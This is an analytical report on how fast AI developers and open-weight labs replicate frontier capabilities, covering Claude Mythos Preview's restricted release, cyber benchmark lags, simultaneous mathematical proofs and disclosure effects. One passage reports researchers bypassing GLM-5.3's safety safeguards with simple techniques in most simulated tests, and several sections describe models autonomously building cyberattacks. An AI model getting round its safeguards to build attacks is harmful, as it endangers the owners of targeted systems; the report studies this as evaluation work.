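A developer can prevent most distillation by withholding a model from the public. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, mainly because it feared people would use the model to attack computer systems. It published test results and gave access to a few dozen organisations. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI announced several of the same mathematical results almost simultaneously, which gives some idea of what leading developers can do without seeing one another's methods.

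### What Anthropic disclosed about Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them without human guidance. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix such flaws before attackers had similar models, and expected that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". It planned to offer models of this class to the public only after developing better safeguards.

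Eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access to the model first, followed by more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Google was also a partner, so at least one competitor had access, though the terms allowed only cybersecurity work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is more than 240 pages long, but most of it covers safety tests and capabilities. It describes the training data only as a mixture of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The most interesting disclosure for a rival was about the pace of progress. Anthropic put its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and compared how fast scores had risen before and after a chosen date:

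slope ratio = recent gain per year / earlier gain per year

The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the date. Anthropic said the gains it could identify came from advances by its human researchers, and it kept the details secret. Rivals therefore learned that there were new advances to find, but not what they were.

Withholding Claude Mythos Preview was unusual for a company that sells access to its best models. The blogger thezvi overstated this in *Claude Mythos*, calling it the first model since GPT-2 that a developer had initially withheld from all public use. DeepMind never released Gopher, and OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 the day it announced the model.

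Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview since 24 February, 42 days before the announcement. Anthropic widened access on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5, a public model with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it still did not disclose either model's size, architecture or training methods. In October it opened its most capable models to security professionals who qualified for one of three levels of access.

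### OpenAI's cyber results within weeks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the whole simulation, in three of ten attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that either model could break into a well-protected company.

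OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also came out in April, completed the same simulation in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. By then AISI had a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six of ten. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance. But the newer version also completed a second, harder simulation that no model had completed before, so Anthropic probably still had a small lead.

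GPT-5.5 was almost certainly not a response to Mythos Preview. Training a frontier model takes months, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview at most a few weeks before GPT-5.5 was released. Even if OpenAI had heard about Mythos Preview when Anthropic's staff began using it, it would have had only about nine weeks to respond. The announcement therefore probably saved OpenAI little or no time.

The date when OpenAI matched Mythos Preview in general capability is harder to establish, because the public couldn't run the usual benchmarks on Mythos Preview. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) converted Anthropic's internal score to Epoch's scale and got 161, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166. Fable 5 scored 160, which suggests that by June the public could use a model about as capable overall.

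OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, 93 days after the Mythos Preview announcement. In a comparison that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI published, GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to Fable 5 on several general tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.5 and Fable 5 63.9. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore probably at about Mythos Preview's general level, though this compares the two only indirectly, through Fable 5. OpenAI may have reached that level before the launch.

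### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The next models to come close were from China. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Zhipu AI, which helped develop GLM-130B in 2022 and now uses the name Z.ai abroad, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Both companies planned to publish their models' weights.

| Model | Announced (2026) | AISI simulation completed | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
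| Mythos Preview | 7 April | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 | 83 | – | 161 (estimate) |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 3 of 10 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | – | 83.6 | 76.5 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 1 of 10 | 80.0 | 32.2 | 155.5 (preliminary) |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | – | 84.5 | 54.4 | – |

The simulation results come from outside testers and the ECI figures from scaling01. Anthropic reported its own CyberGym score. The other CyberGym scores and all the ExploitBench scores come from Zhipu AI's model page, *GLM-5.3*. CyberGym measures whether a model can reproduce known software flaws from a description. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets toward turning a flaw into a working attack, a much harder task.

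Kimi K3 scored well behind the leading models on cyber tasks in outside tests. AISI tested it jointly with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it averaged 17 steps in the network simulation, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. That was closer to Opus 4.6's 16 than to Mythos Preview's 22. Kimi K3 did not reach the most severe outcome on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the leading models reached it on 20 on average.

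Kimi K3 completed the simulation once, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This counts as a match if a single success by any follower is enough. AISI and CAISI noted that four publicly released closed models had already completed it, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten.

GLM-5.3 is a stronger candidate. It scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on CyberGym only 129 days after the announcement. However, the two companies ran the test differently, and Zhipu AI set no time limit. CyberGym also no longer separates the best models well. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored 77.2 to Opus 4.6's 67, but did no better than Opus 4.6 in AISI's tests.

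GLM-5.3 clearly trails GPT-5.6 Sol on harder tests. It scored 22 points lower on ExploitBench. On a third benchmark, ExploitGym, it solved 130 of 869 tasks within six hours, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293. Zhipu AI reported these figures itself and has little reason to exaggerate a rival's lead.

Anthropic's staff nevertheless said in September that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) bases this claim on GLM-5.3's ability to build complete attacks without human help. The researchers also used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu AI, but the ability to build such attacks is what had worried Anthropic in April, and a model can have that ability without being as good at it as Mythos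 Preview.

On Epoch AI's cyber index, however, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model but had not caught up with Mythos Preview. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 at the level that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Kimi K3 also trailed in general capability. Its preliminary ECI score has a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2, which barely overlaps the interval for Mythos Preview. scaling01 projected from each company's trend that Moonshot and Zhipu AI would reach an ECI score of 161 in the last days of December 2026. Projecting from the trend for all Chinese models gave a date of March 2027.

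The evidence as of early December 2026 suggests that open-weight models had matched Mythos Preview on one benchmark and could do some of the same things. Outside tests had not shown any of them to equal it on cyber tasks as a whole or in general capability. AISI had warned in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the average lag it had measured, four to seven months, didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

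It is unclear how much Anthropic's secrecy slowed these followers. Zhipu AI built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and credits every improvement to further training, which raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4 to 54.4 in about two months. *GLM-5.3* attributes the cyber gains to scaling up this training and describes them as faster than expected. If so, the company may have needed no details of Anthropic's method. Zhipu AI held back the weights for two weeks to work on safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

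### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Multiple discovery is easier to study with mathematical results than with benchmark scores, because two companies have either proved the same statement or they haven't. The first such pair of proofs concerned 3-SAT, a standard computer science problem of deciding whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps.

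The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that no algorithm could avoid this kind of growth. It claimed that for some constant *δ* > 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem in fewer than 2<sup>*δn*</sup> steps. An algorithm refutes the hypothesis if it solves every 3-SAT problem in 2<sup>*o*(*n*)</sup> steps, where *o*(*n*) is a quantity that becomes negligible compared with *n* as *n* grows. The square root of *n* is one example, since it is 10% of *n* when *n* is 100 but 1% when *n* is 10,000. Such an algorithm can still be slow, so P versus NP, the question of whether problems like 3-SAT have fast algorithms, remains open.

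On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). It came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), reporting that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input.

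If Anthropic's date is right, its model can't have learned the algorithm from OpenAI's release ten days later. A rumour that OpenAI had refuted the hypothesis could still have helped, even without details. Researchers had assumed the hypothesis was true in many other proofs, and someone who learns that it is false knows to look for a fast algorithm instead of trying to prove that none exists. There is no evidence of such a rumour, but the date alone can't rule one out.

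The ten days run from Anthropic's discovery to OpenAI's publication, so they also don't measure how far apart the companies were. OpenAI must have found its proof before publishing it, and either company could have been first.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of the release. They had failed to find any refutation for more than two decades, so publication saved them a great deal of time. They could now reproduce the proof, but reading it didn't give them a model that could find the next one. Similarly, someone who was told about a few of the flaws Mythos Preview found could fix them without having the model.

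### VP ≠ VNP on the same day

On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P and NP are different. It had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs concern two quantities that look almost the same. For a two-by-two table of numbers with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, they are:

determinant = *ad* − *bc*

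permanent = *ad* + *bc*

For larger tables, the determinant and the permanent both add up one product for each way of choosing one entry from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of these products a minus sign. The minus signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can find the determinant of an *n*-by-*n* table in roughly *n*<sup>3</sup> steps. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of *n*.

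The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that both releases included Lean versions. OpenAI probably had its proof already, since it would otherwise have had to find, write up and formalise one within hours of seeing Anthropic's. The most natural explanation is that a company with a finished result publishes quickly once a rival does, to avoid losing the credit. Release dates can therefore be much closer together than the discoveries were, and a same-day release is weaker evidence about timing than Anthropic's 16 October date.

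### Weaknesses in cryptography

The third pair is the least revealing. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) did not name the algorithms, and the companies are withholding their methods. They told the US government first. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

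Outsiders don't know whether the companies found the same weaknesses or used similar methods, or when either company made its discovery. The statement still gives other developers some guidance, because it says that such weaknesses exist and that AI can find them. It also narrows the search by saying that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

### Why rivals found the same results

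Commey's model of how long groups take to replace a withheld model can also show how likely it is that two companies make the same discovery independently within days. Suppose that each company solves a problem at a constant rate and would take *m* days on average. Once one has solved it, the chance that the other does so within the next ten days is

1 − *e*<sup>−10/*m*</sup>

This is about 3% if *m* is a year and 28% if *m* is a month. A close pair would be surprising if both companies had been making slow, steady progress for years, but much less surprising if both had recently trained models that could solve such problems in weeks. AI progress makes the second explanation more plausible. Both companies could also read the same published mathematics and had reason to try the same famous problems.

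There is also a selection effect, because near-simultaneous discoveries attract more attention than those made by one company. Companies may try hundreds of open problems, and even a 3% chance of two companies solving a given problem at about the same time would produce a few such pairs. Leading developers don't reach every result together. For example, OpenAI had no known counterpart to Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced on 20 November.

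Even so, the pairs suggest that keeping a particular proof secret gains a company little time over a rival with a similarly capable model. GPT-5.5's arrival so soon after Mythos Preview suggests the same about cyber capabilities.

These results are much weaker evidence about the effect of keeping training methods secret. Anthropic and OpenAI may have discovered similar methods separately or learned them from each other, and the proofs and their dates don't show which. Both companies also had the money, chips and staff to train frontier models, so their results don't show how long a developer with less of each would take. A published proof gives such a developer an answer it might not have found for years, but the developer could still take a long time to match the models if their training methods are withheld.

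## How far behind followers have been, by measurement

The cases so far each concern a few models, but several organisations have measured the lag across many, usually by comparing the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Their estimates range from about two to ten months. Much of that spread comes from differences in how they measure the lag.

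### How to compute a lag from benchmark scores

The basic method is to take a follower's score, find the first leader that reached it, and count the days between the two releases. A single benchmark works only for a few years, because models eventually get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by giving each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. Epoch then chooses these numbers so that the predicted scores

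score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

come as close as possible to the real ones. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the other scores shift a little whenever it adds new results.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gives it a score of 151.6. GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025, scored slightly lower, at 150.0. The first closed model to score higher than Kimi K2.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore 153 days, or about five months, behind.

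This result depends on what counts as a match. Kimi K2.6's uncertainty interval, 148.4 to 159.3, is wide enough to include the score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later. To allow for this uncertainty, Epoch recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores. It counts a follower as level with a leader if the follower scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If this rule made Kimi K2.6 level with every closed model released before 5 February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger ones, its lag would be 74 days instead of 153.

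The 153 days are a backward-looking gap, which measures how long ago the leaders reached the best follower's current level. A forward-looking gap measures how long a follower takes to match a leader's model. People preparing for a new capability to spread usually want the forward-looking gap, but nobody can measure it until a follower has caught up.

The two gaps can differ a lot even for the same release. Kimi K2.6 was also the first open-weight model to score above GPT-5, which had come out 256 days earlier (GLM-5.1 had come within 0.1 points two weeks before Kimi K2.6). The backward-looking gap, counted from the newer model that Kimi K2.6 had almost matched, was five months, while the forward-looking gap for GPT-5 was more than eight. The gaps differ because leading models improve in jumps, and Kimi K2.6's score fell between GPT-5's and the newer model's.

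### Estimates for general capability

Epoch AI has published three averages based on its index. Other estimates come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

| Source | Followers | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1–5.3) |
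| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 months |
| Mozilla | Open-weight models | Published September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The first two rows don't show that the gap grew. For the 2025 figure, Epoch measured the time between the two groups at every score that both had reached. For the 2026 figure, it took the best open-weight model on each day and found when the leaders had last been level with it. The difference between the two averages is also well within the uncertainty of the 2025 figure.

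The four-month figure depends heavily on the generous rule for ties. Without that rule, Epoch AI gets six months. The average difference in score was 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11), about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

The average lag for Chinese models is twice that of open-weight models over almost the same period, although nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. One reason is that the Chinese series excludes Meta's models. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, briefly closing the open-weight gap. Epoch AI also used a stricter rule for the Chinese series, counting two models as level only if they were within one point. It also averaged the lag over days, so a long wait, such as the 14 months it took a Chinese model to match GPT-4, counts toward the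 average for every day it lasts.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, based its estimate on data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task a model can complete half of the time. (It counts length as the time a skilled person would need.) A lag in months translates into a difference in task length:

ratio of task lengths = 2<sup>lag / doubling time</sup>

The length of tasks the leading closed models could handle doubled every 5.5 months, so with a 4.4-month lead they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as followers could. For someone whose tasks are all short, the lag may make no practical difference.

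Raschka has the newest figures, from an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind closed models, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first public closed model to reach the same score. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

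Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore also scored higher than Claude Fable 5, which was about as capable overall as Claude Mythos Preview. By this index, an open-weight model had probably reached Mythos Preview's general level by early November, about seven months after Anthropic announced it. The evidence is indirect because Raschka compared only publicly available models, and it doesn't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro had caught up on cyber tasks.

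A single index can give a misleading trend. In the not entirely serious title *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) used the date when the shrinking gap on Artificial Analysis's main index would reach zero if it followed a straight line. When Dborin repeated the exercise with 18 separate benchmarks, the average gap stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's count for the best open-weight model was 93 days.

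These figures are all for models that need expensive hardware. Models that can run on a single consumer graphics card lag further behind the frontier, by up to a year according to a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI.

### Estimates for cyber skills

Estimates for cyber skills are more useful to people planning defences than a general average. The UK's AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had estimated a lag of six to ten months from internal tests.

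The four-month and seven-month figures come from different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the simulated takeover of a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. AISI also couldn't tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't carry out a long plan.

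CAISI also put GLM-5.2's cyber skills at about the level of Opus 4.6. It judged the model to be about two months further behind in general capability, at the level of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The two government institutes, CAISI and AISI, found the same four-month lag in cyber skills using different tests, except in AISI's longer simulations.

Barry's estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind closed models could be counted back from October, when Epoch published it, instead of from August, when the model was announced. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the estimate as a comparison between today's best open-weight model and the closed models of six to seven months ago. Counting from October would match GLM-5.3 with closed models from March or April instead of January or February.

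Lyptus Research measured the length of cyber tasks that models could complete and estimated that open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind closed models, according to The Decoder. The task length for closed models had been doubling about every 5.7 months since 2024, so open-weight models could complete tasks about half as long.

In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. This 3.4-fold increase equals about ten months of progress at the recent rate. If some models make better use of extra tokens than others, and a test stops every model early, the error in the measured lag could be larger than the lag itself.

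Open-weight models are also cheaper to run, which a comparison of scores doesn't measure. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. An attacker with a fixed budget could give GLM-5.2 more than twice as many attempts.

### Kimi K3's position in July 2026

Kimi K3 shows how much a lag can vary with the skill tested. A few days after the model was announced on 16 July, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) placed it level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the company's general index.

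Kimi K3 did even better on AA-Briefcase, a test in which models work through thousands of files to produce spreadsheets, presentations and other office documents. It scored 1543, behind Claude Fable 5 at 1574 but ahead of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 1501. These are Elo ratings, and on the usual scale a 31-point difference means that Fable 5 would win about 54% of direct comparisons. Fable 5 had been public for 37 days when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. However, Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

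On the Epoch index, Kimi K3's preliminary score of 155.5 roughly matched what OpenAI had reached with GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February, 161 days earlier. On ExploitBench, it scored 32.2%, less than half the 76.2% average of the leading American models, according to The Decoder. Moonshot was about five weeks behind on office work, about five months behind on a broad average, and far behind in building attacks.

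### Public and private benchmarks

When a benchmark's questions are public, developers can tune their models to it, and the questions can end up in the training data by accident. A 2026 comparison of nine public and eight private benchmarks suggests that this makes open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are. It measured the time between a closed model first crossing a score threshold and an open-weight model crossing the same one, with thresholds usually set five percentage points apart. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, and had been growing on both since early 2025. Epoch AI warns that its own four-month average may be too low because of the same problems with public questions.

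CAISI's test results for GLM-5.2 seem to fit this explanation, but they also show a problem with it.

| Benchmark | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
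| ExploitBench (building attacks) | Public | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |

GLM-5.2 nearly matched the closed models on GPQA Diamond but was far behind them on PortBench. Zhipu AI had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, while CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. But GLM-5.2 also did badly on ExploitBench, which is public. GPQA Diamond is now so easy for leading models that none can score much higher than the others. Private benchmarks are often newer and harder, so difficulty may explain part of the difference between public and private results.

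Other problems could make the lag on private benchmarks look longer than it is. Testers often use an outside company to host an open-weight model so that its developer never sees the questions, but the model sometimes performs slightly worse there than on its developer's own servers. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce the developer's published scores. Leading developers also have more access to some private benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, has had access to problems from FrontierMath, one of the eight benchmarks.

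Kimi K3 is a counterexample, because it came second on AA-Briefcase, which is fully private. Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, fits the pattern better. It was 6.5 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3.1 on Epoch's index, a lead nearly as large as the average gap between open and closed models, but CAISI found it only a modest improvement over DeepSeek-V3.1. On balance, open-weight models are probably further behind on new and difficult tasks than public scores suggest, but it is much less certain that the true lag is twice as long.

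### Leads that followers have not yet matched

An average lag that counts only the records followers have matched is usually too low, because it leaves out the unmatched records, which tend to take longer. Suppose leaders set four records. Followers matched two of them after two and four months, and the other two are still unmatched after seven and nine months. The average for the matched records is three months. Even if followers matched the other two today, the average for all four would be (2 + 4 + 7 + 9) / 4 = 5.5 months.

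Epoch AI's 2025 average lag of 3.5 months covered only scores that open-weight models had also reached, so it left out leads they had not yet closed. When Epoch published the average on 30 October, OpenAI's o3 had been out for 197 days and was still 4.5 points ahead of the best open-weight model Epoch had scored, but the average did not include this lead. In Epoch's later data, the first open-weight model to score above o3 was Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, 286 days after o3.

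Some of that lead came from missing data. Epoch said at the time that it hadn't yet scored several recent open-weight models, and one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released 100 days after o3, later scored within 1.5 points of it. The lead lasted either 100 or 286 days, depending on how close a follower has to come to count as having caught up.

Measuring the lag back from each day, as Epoch did in 2026, partly solves this problem, because the lag keeps growing until a better follower appears. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 64 to 93 days in the 29 days after its release. But this kind of count doesn't measure how far the leaders have advanced since. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. No one knows yet how long an open-weight model will take to reach 368.

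These measurements also leave out models that leaders have not released. Epoch AI scores only models with enough public test results, and Raschka starts counting when the public can use a model. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for 105 days before the public could use a model about as capable, Fable 5, so counting from the public release misses up to 105 days of Anthropic's lead. Followers hold models back too, as Zhipu AI did with GLM-5.3's weights, but often for less time.

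### Why these averages say little about disclosure

All of these series group models by the kind of follower, such as open-weight or Chinese. For example, "open-weight" describes what Moonshot disclosed about Kimi K3, not what OpenAI or Anthropic had disclosed about the models Moonshot was catching up with. Measuring the effect of disclosure would require grouping the leaders' models by what their developers revealed, then comparing how long followers took to match each group.

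The average lags can't show how long followers would take without hosted access, or how much sooner they would catch up with a full description of the method, because the form of disclosure has barely varied. From GPT-4 onwards, the leading developers have nearly always offered hosted access and published test results while keeping most of their methods secret. The main exception was Mythos Preview, for about two months. Followers could use the leaders' models almost throughout, and some are accused of training on those models' outputs.

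The series also leave out other companies with closed models, which are the followers most like the leaders. Google had plenty of chips, data and experienced staff, and the same access to its rivals' models as everyone else. Yet it was still behind in October 2026, when Mantell and Stewart wrote that it was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. Its Gemini 4 Argon had just tied Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out in early September, but two newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI were already ahead. Companies with similar resources can therefore be a month or two apart, so a shortage of chips or information can't explain all of an open-weight model's lag.

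## What the cases have in common, and whether disclosure caused the speed

The leading developers disclosed similar amounts about their recent models, but the individual cases from 2019 to 2026 vary more. Each lag in the table runs from the leader's first public disclosure to the follower's public release.

| System | What the leader disclosed at first | First comparable system | First open-weight one | Cost of copying | Main obstacle |
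|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Method paper, smallest model's weights | Grover, 3.5 months | OpenGPT-2, 6 months | About $50,000 for one run | Compute, for students |
| GPT-3 | Method paper, then hosted access | Naver's model, 12 months | GLM-130B, 26 months | About $6 million in compute (OPT-175B) | Compute |
| AlphaFold 2 | Results and an outline | RoseTTAFold, 6.5 months (to its preprint) | AlphaFold 2 itself, 7 months | About 50,000 GPU-hours (OpenFold) | Working out the design |
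| LLaMA | Method paper, weights for approved researchers | RedPajama's small model, 10 weeks | Leaked weights, 1 week | Up to $340,000 for a run at the smallest size | Undescribed data choices |
| GPT-4 | Test results, hosted access | Claude 3 Opus, 12 months | DeepSeek-V2 or Llama 3.1, 14–16 months | 10<sup>24</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Compute |
| AlphaFold 3 | Pseudocode, limited hosted access | Chai-1, 4 months | Boltz-1 (free for any use), 6 months | A quarter of the original's compute (Boltz-1) | Untested details, training data |
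| o1 | Test results, hosted access | R1, 4 months | R1, 4 months | $294,000, plus a $5.3 million base model | A strong base model |
| R1 | Method paper and weights | QwQ-32B, 6 weeks | R1 itself, at once | Nothing for the weights | Unpublished training data |
| Mythos Preview | Announcement, restricted access | GPT-5.5, within weeks (cyber skills) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 7 months (general capability only) | Unknown | Unknown |

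Some of these matches are approximate or unconfirmed. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2, GLM-130B may not have equalled GPT-3, and only Alibaba has claimed that QwQ-32B performs as well as R1. Public dates also leave out earlier, unannounced successes, such as Gopher, which DeepMind finished 7 months after the GPT-3 paper. The table has no row for the companies accused of training on Claude and GPT outputs, because outsiders can't tell which of their models this training helped.

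### Cost predicts the lag better than form does

In these cases, the form of disclosure explains very little about how quickly others replicated a capability. A comparable system took from six weeks (R1) to a year (GPT-3) to appear when the leader published its method, and from a few weeks (Mythos Preview) to a year (GPT-4) when the leader hid most of its method.

Training cost explains the lags better than the form of disclosure does. GPT-3 and GPT-4 have the longest lags, and their followers had to train very large models from scratch. Followers of GPT-2, AlphaFold 3 and o1 needed much less new training and caught up in about four months. Mythos Preview is an exception because models of its class are expensive, yet the lag was short. OpenAI had almost certainly begun its own model before Anthropic announced anything.

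How long the public waited for open weights also depended on followers' decisions, which the leader didn't control. Open weights came 14 months after the first model comparable to GPT-3, but only two to four months after the first one comparable to GPT-4, and R1 was both the first model to match o1 and the first open-weight model to do so. The wait shortened even as OpenAI became more secretive, and much of the change came from followers such as Meta and DeepSeek choosing to release the weights of their best models.

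Withholding a system can also prompt others to replicate it, because some people who can't get adequate access build their own, as happened with GPT-2, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 3. Releasing the weights removes that motive, and others no longer have to wait for a replication.

### Why the table can't rank forms of disclosure

Developers decide what to disclose for reasons that are themselves related to how fast others will copy them. They guard their most commercially valuable systems, which are also the ones rivals spend most to match. OpenAI hid the methods behind GPT-4 and o1 when rivals were pouring money into language models, so the time rivals took to catch up makes secrecy look less effective than it probably was. LLaMA probably makes openness look more effective than it was, because Meta shared a model that was already well behind the frontier and would have been easier to match whatever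 Meta disclosed.

Some rivals may also have started work before the disclosure, as DeepSeek perhaps did before o1. If a follower is nearly finished, the lag will be short even if the leader discloses nothing.

Later followers had better chips, free software for large training runs and more published research. Among language models, the later cases were also mostly the more secretive ones, so a simple comparison makes secrecy appear to speed up replication when the speed came from better tools.

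GPT-3 and o1 show how far such differences can distort a ranking. OpenAI published GPT-3's method, and outsiders waited 26 months for comparable weights. It hid o1's method, and they waited four. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a published method always saves followers three months. The lags in months would then be:

| | Method published | Method hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 26 (observed) | 29 |
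| o1 | 1 | 4 (observed) |

Publication shortens the lag in both rows, but only one figure in each row is observable. Between those two figures, the lag is 22 months longer where the method was published, because of other differences between the cases, above all the cost of training and the followers' starting points in 2020 and 2024.

Nine cases are too few to correct for all of this statistically. A fair test needs disclosure to change for a reason unrelated to the invention. No frontier AI developer has chosen at random what to publish, but in other fields a few laws and accidents have changed disclosure in a nearly random way.

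### Evidence from patents and biology

Rivals learn a good deal even when a company tries to keep its work secret. In a 1985 study using data from 100 American firms, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

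The closest AI equivalent is a developer that sells a model but hides its method, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. If methods leak within a year, publishing one can save followers at most about that year. The comparison is loose because a rival can buy many industrial products and take them apart, whereas a user of a hosted model sees only its outputs. Mansfield also measured when rivals had the information, not when they had a competing product, and the results don't show what would have happened if the firms had published.

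For that, economists usually compare two groups, only one of which experienced a change in disclosure:

effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the unaffected group)

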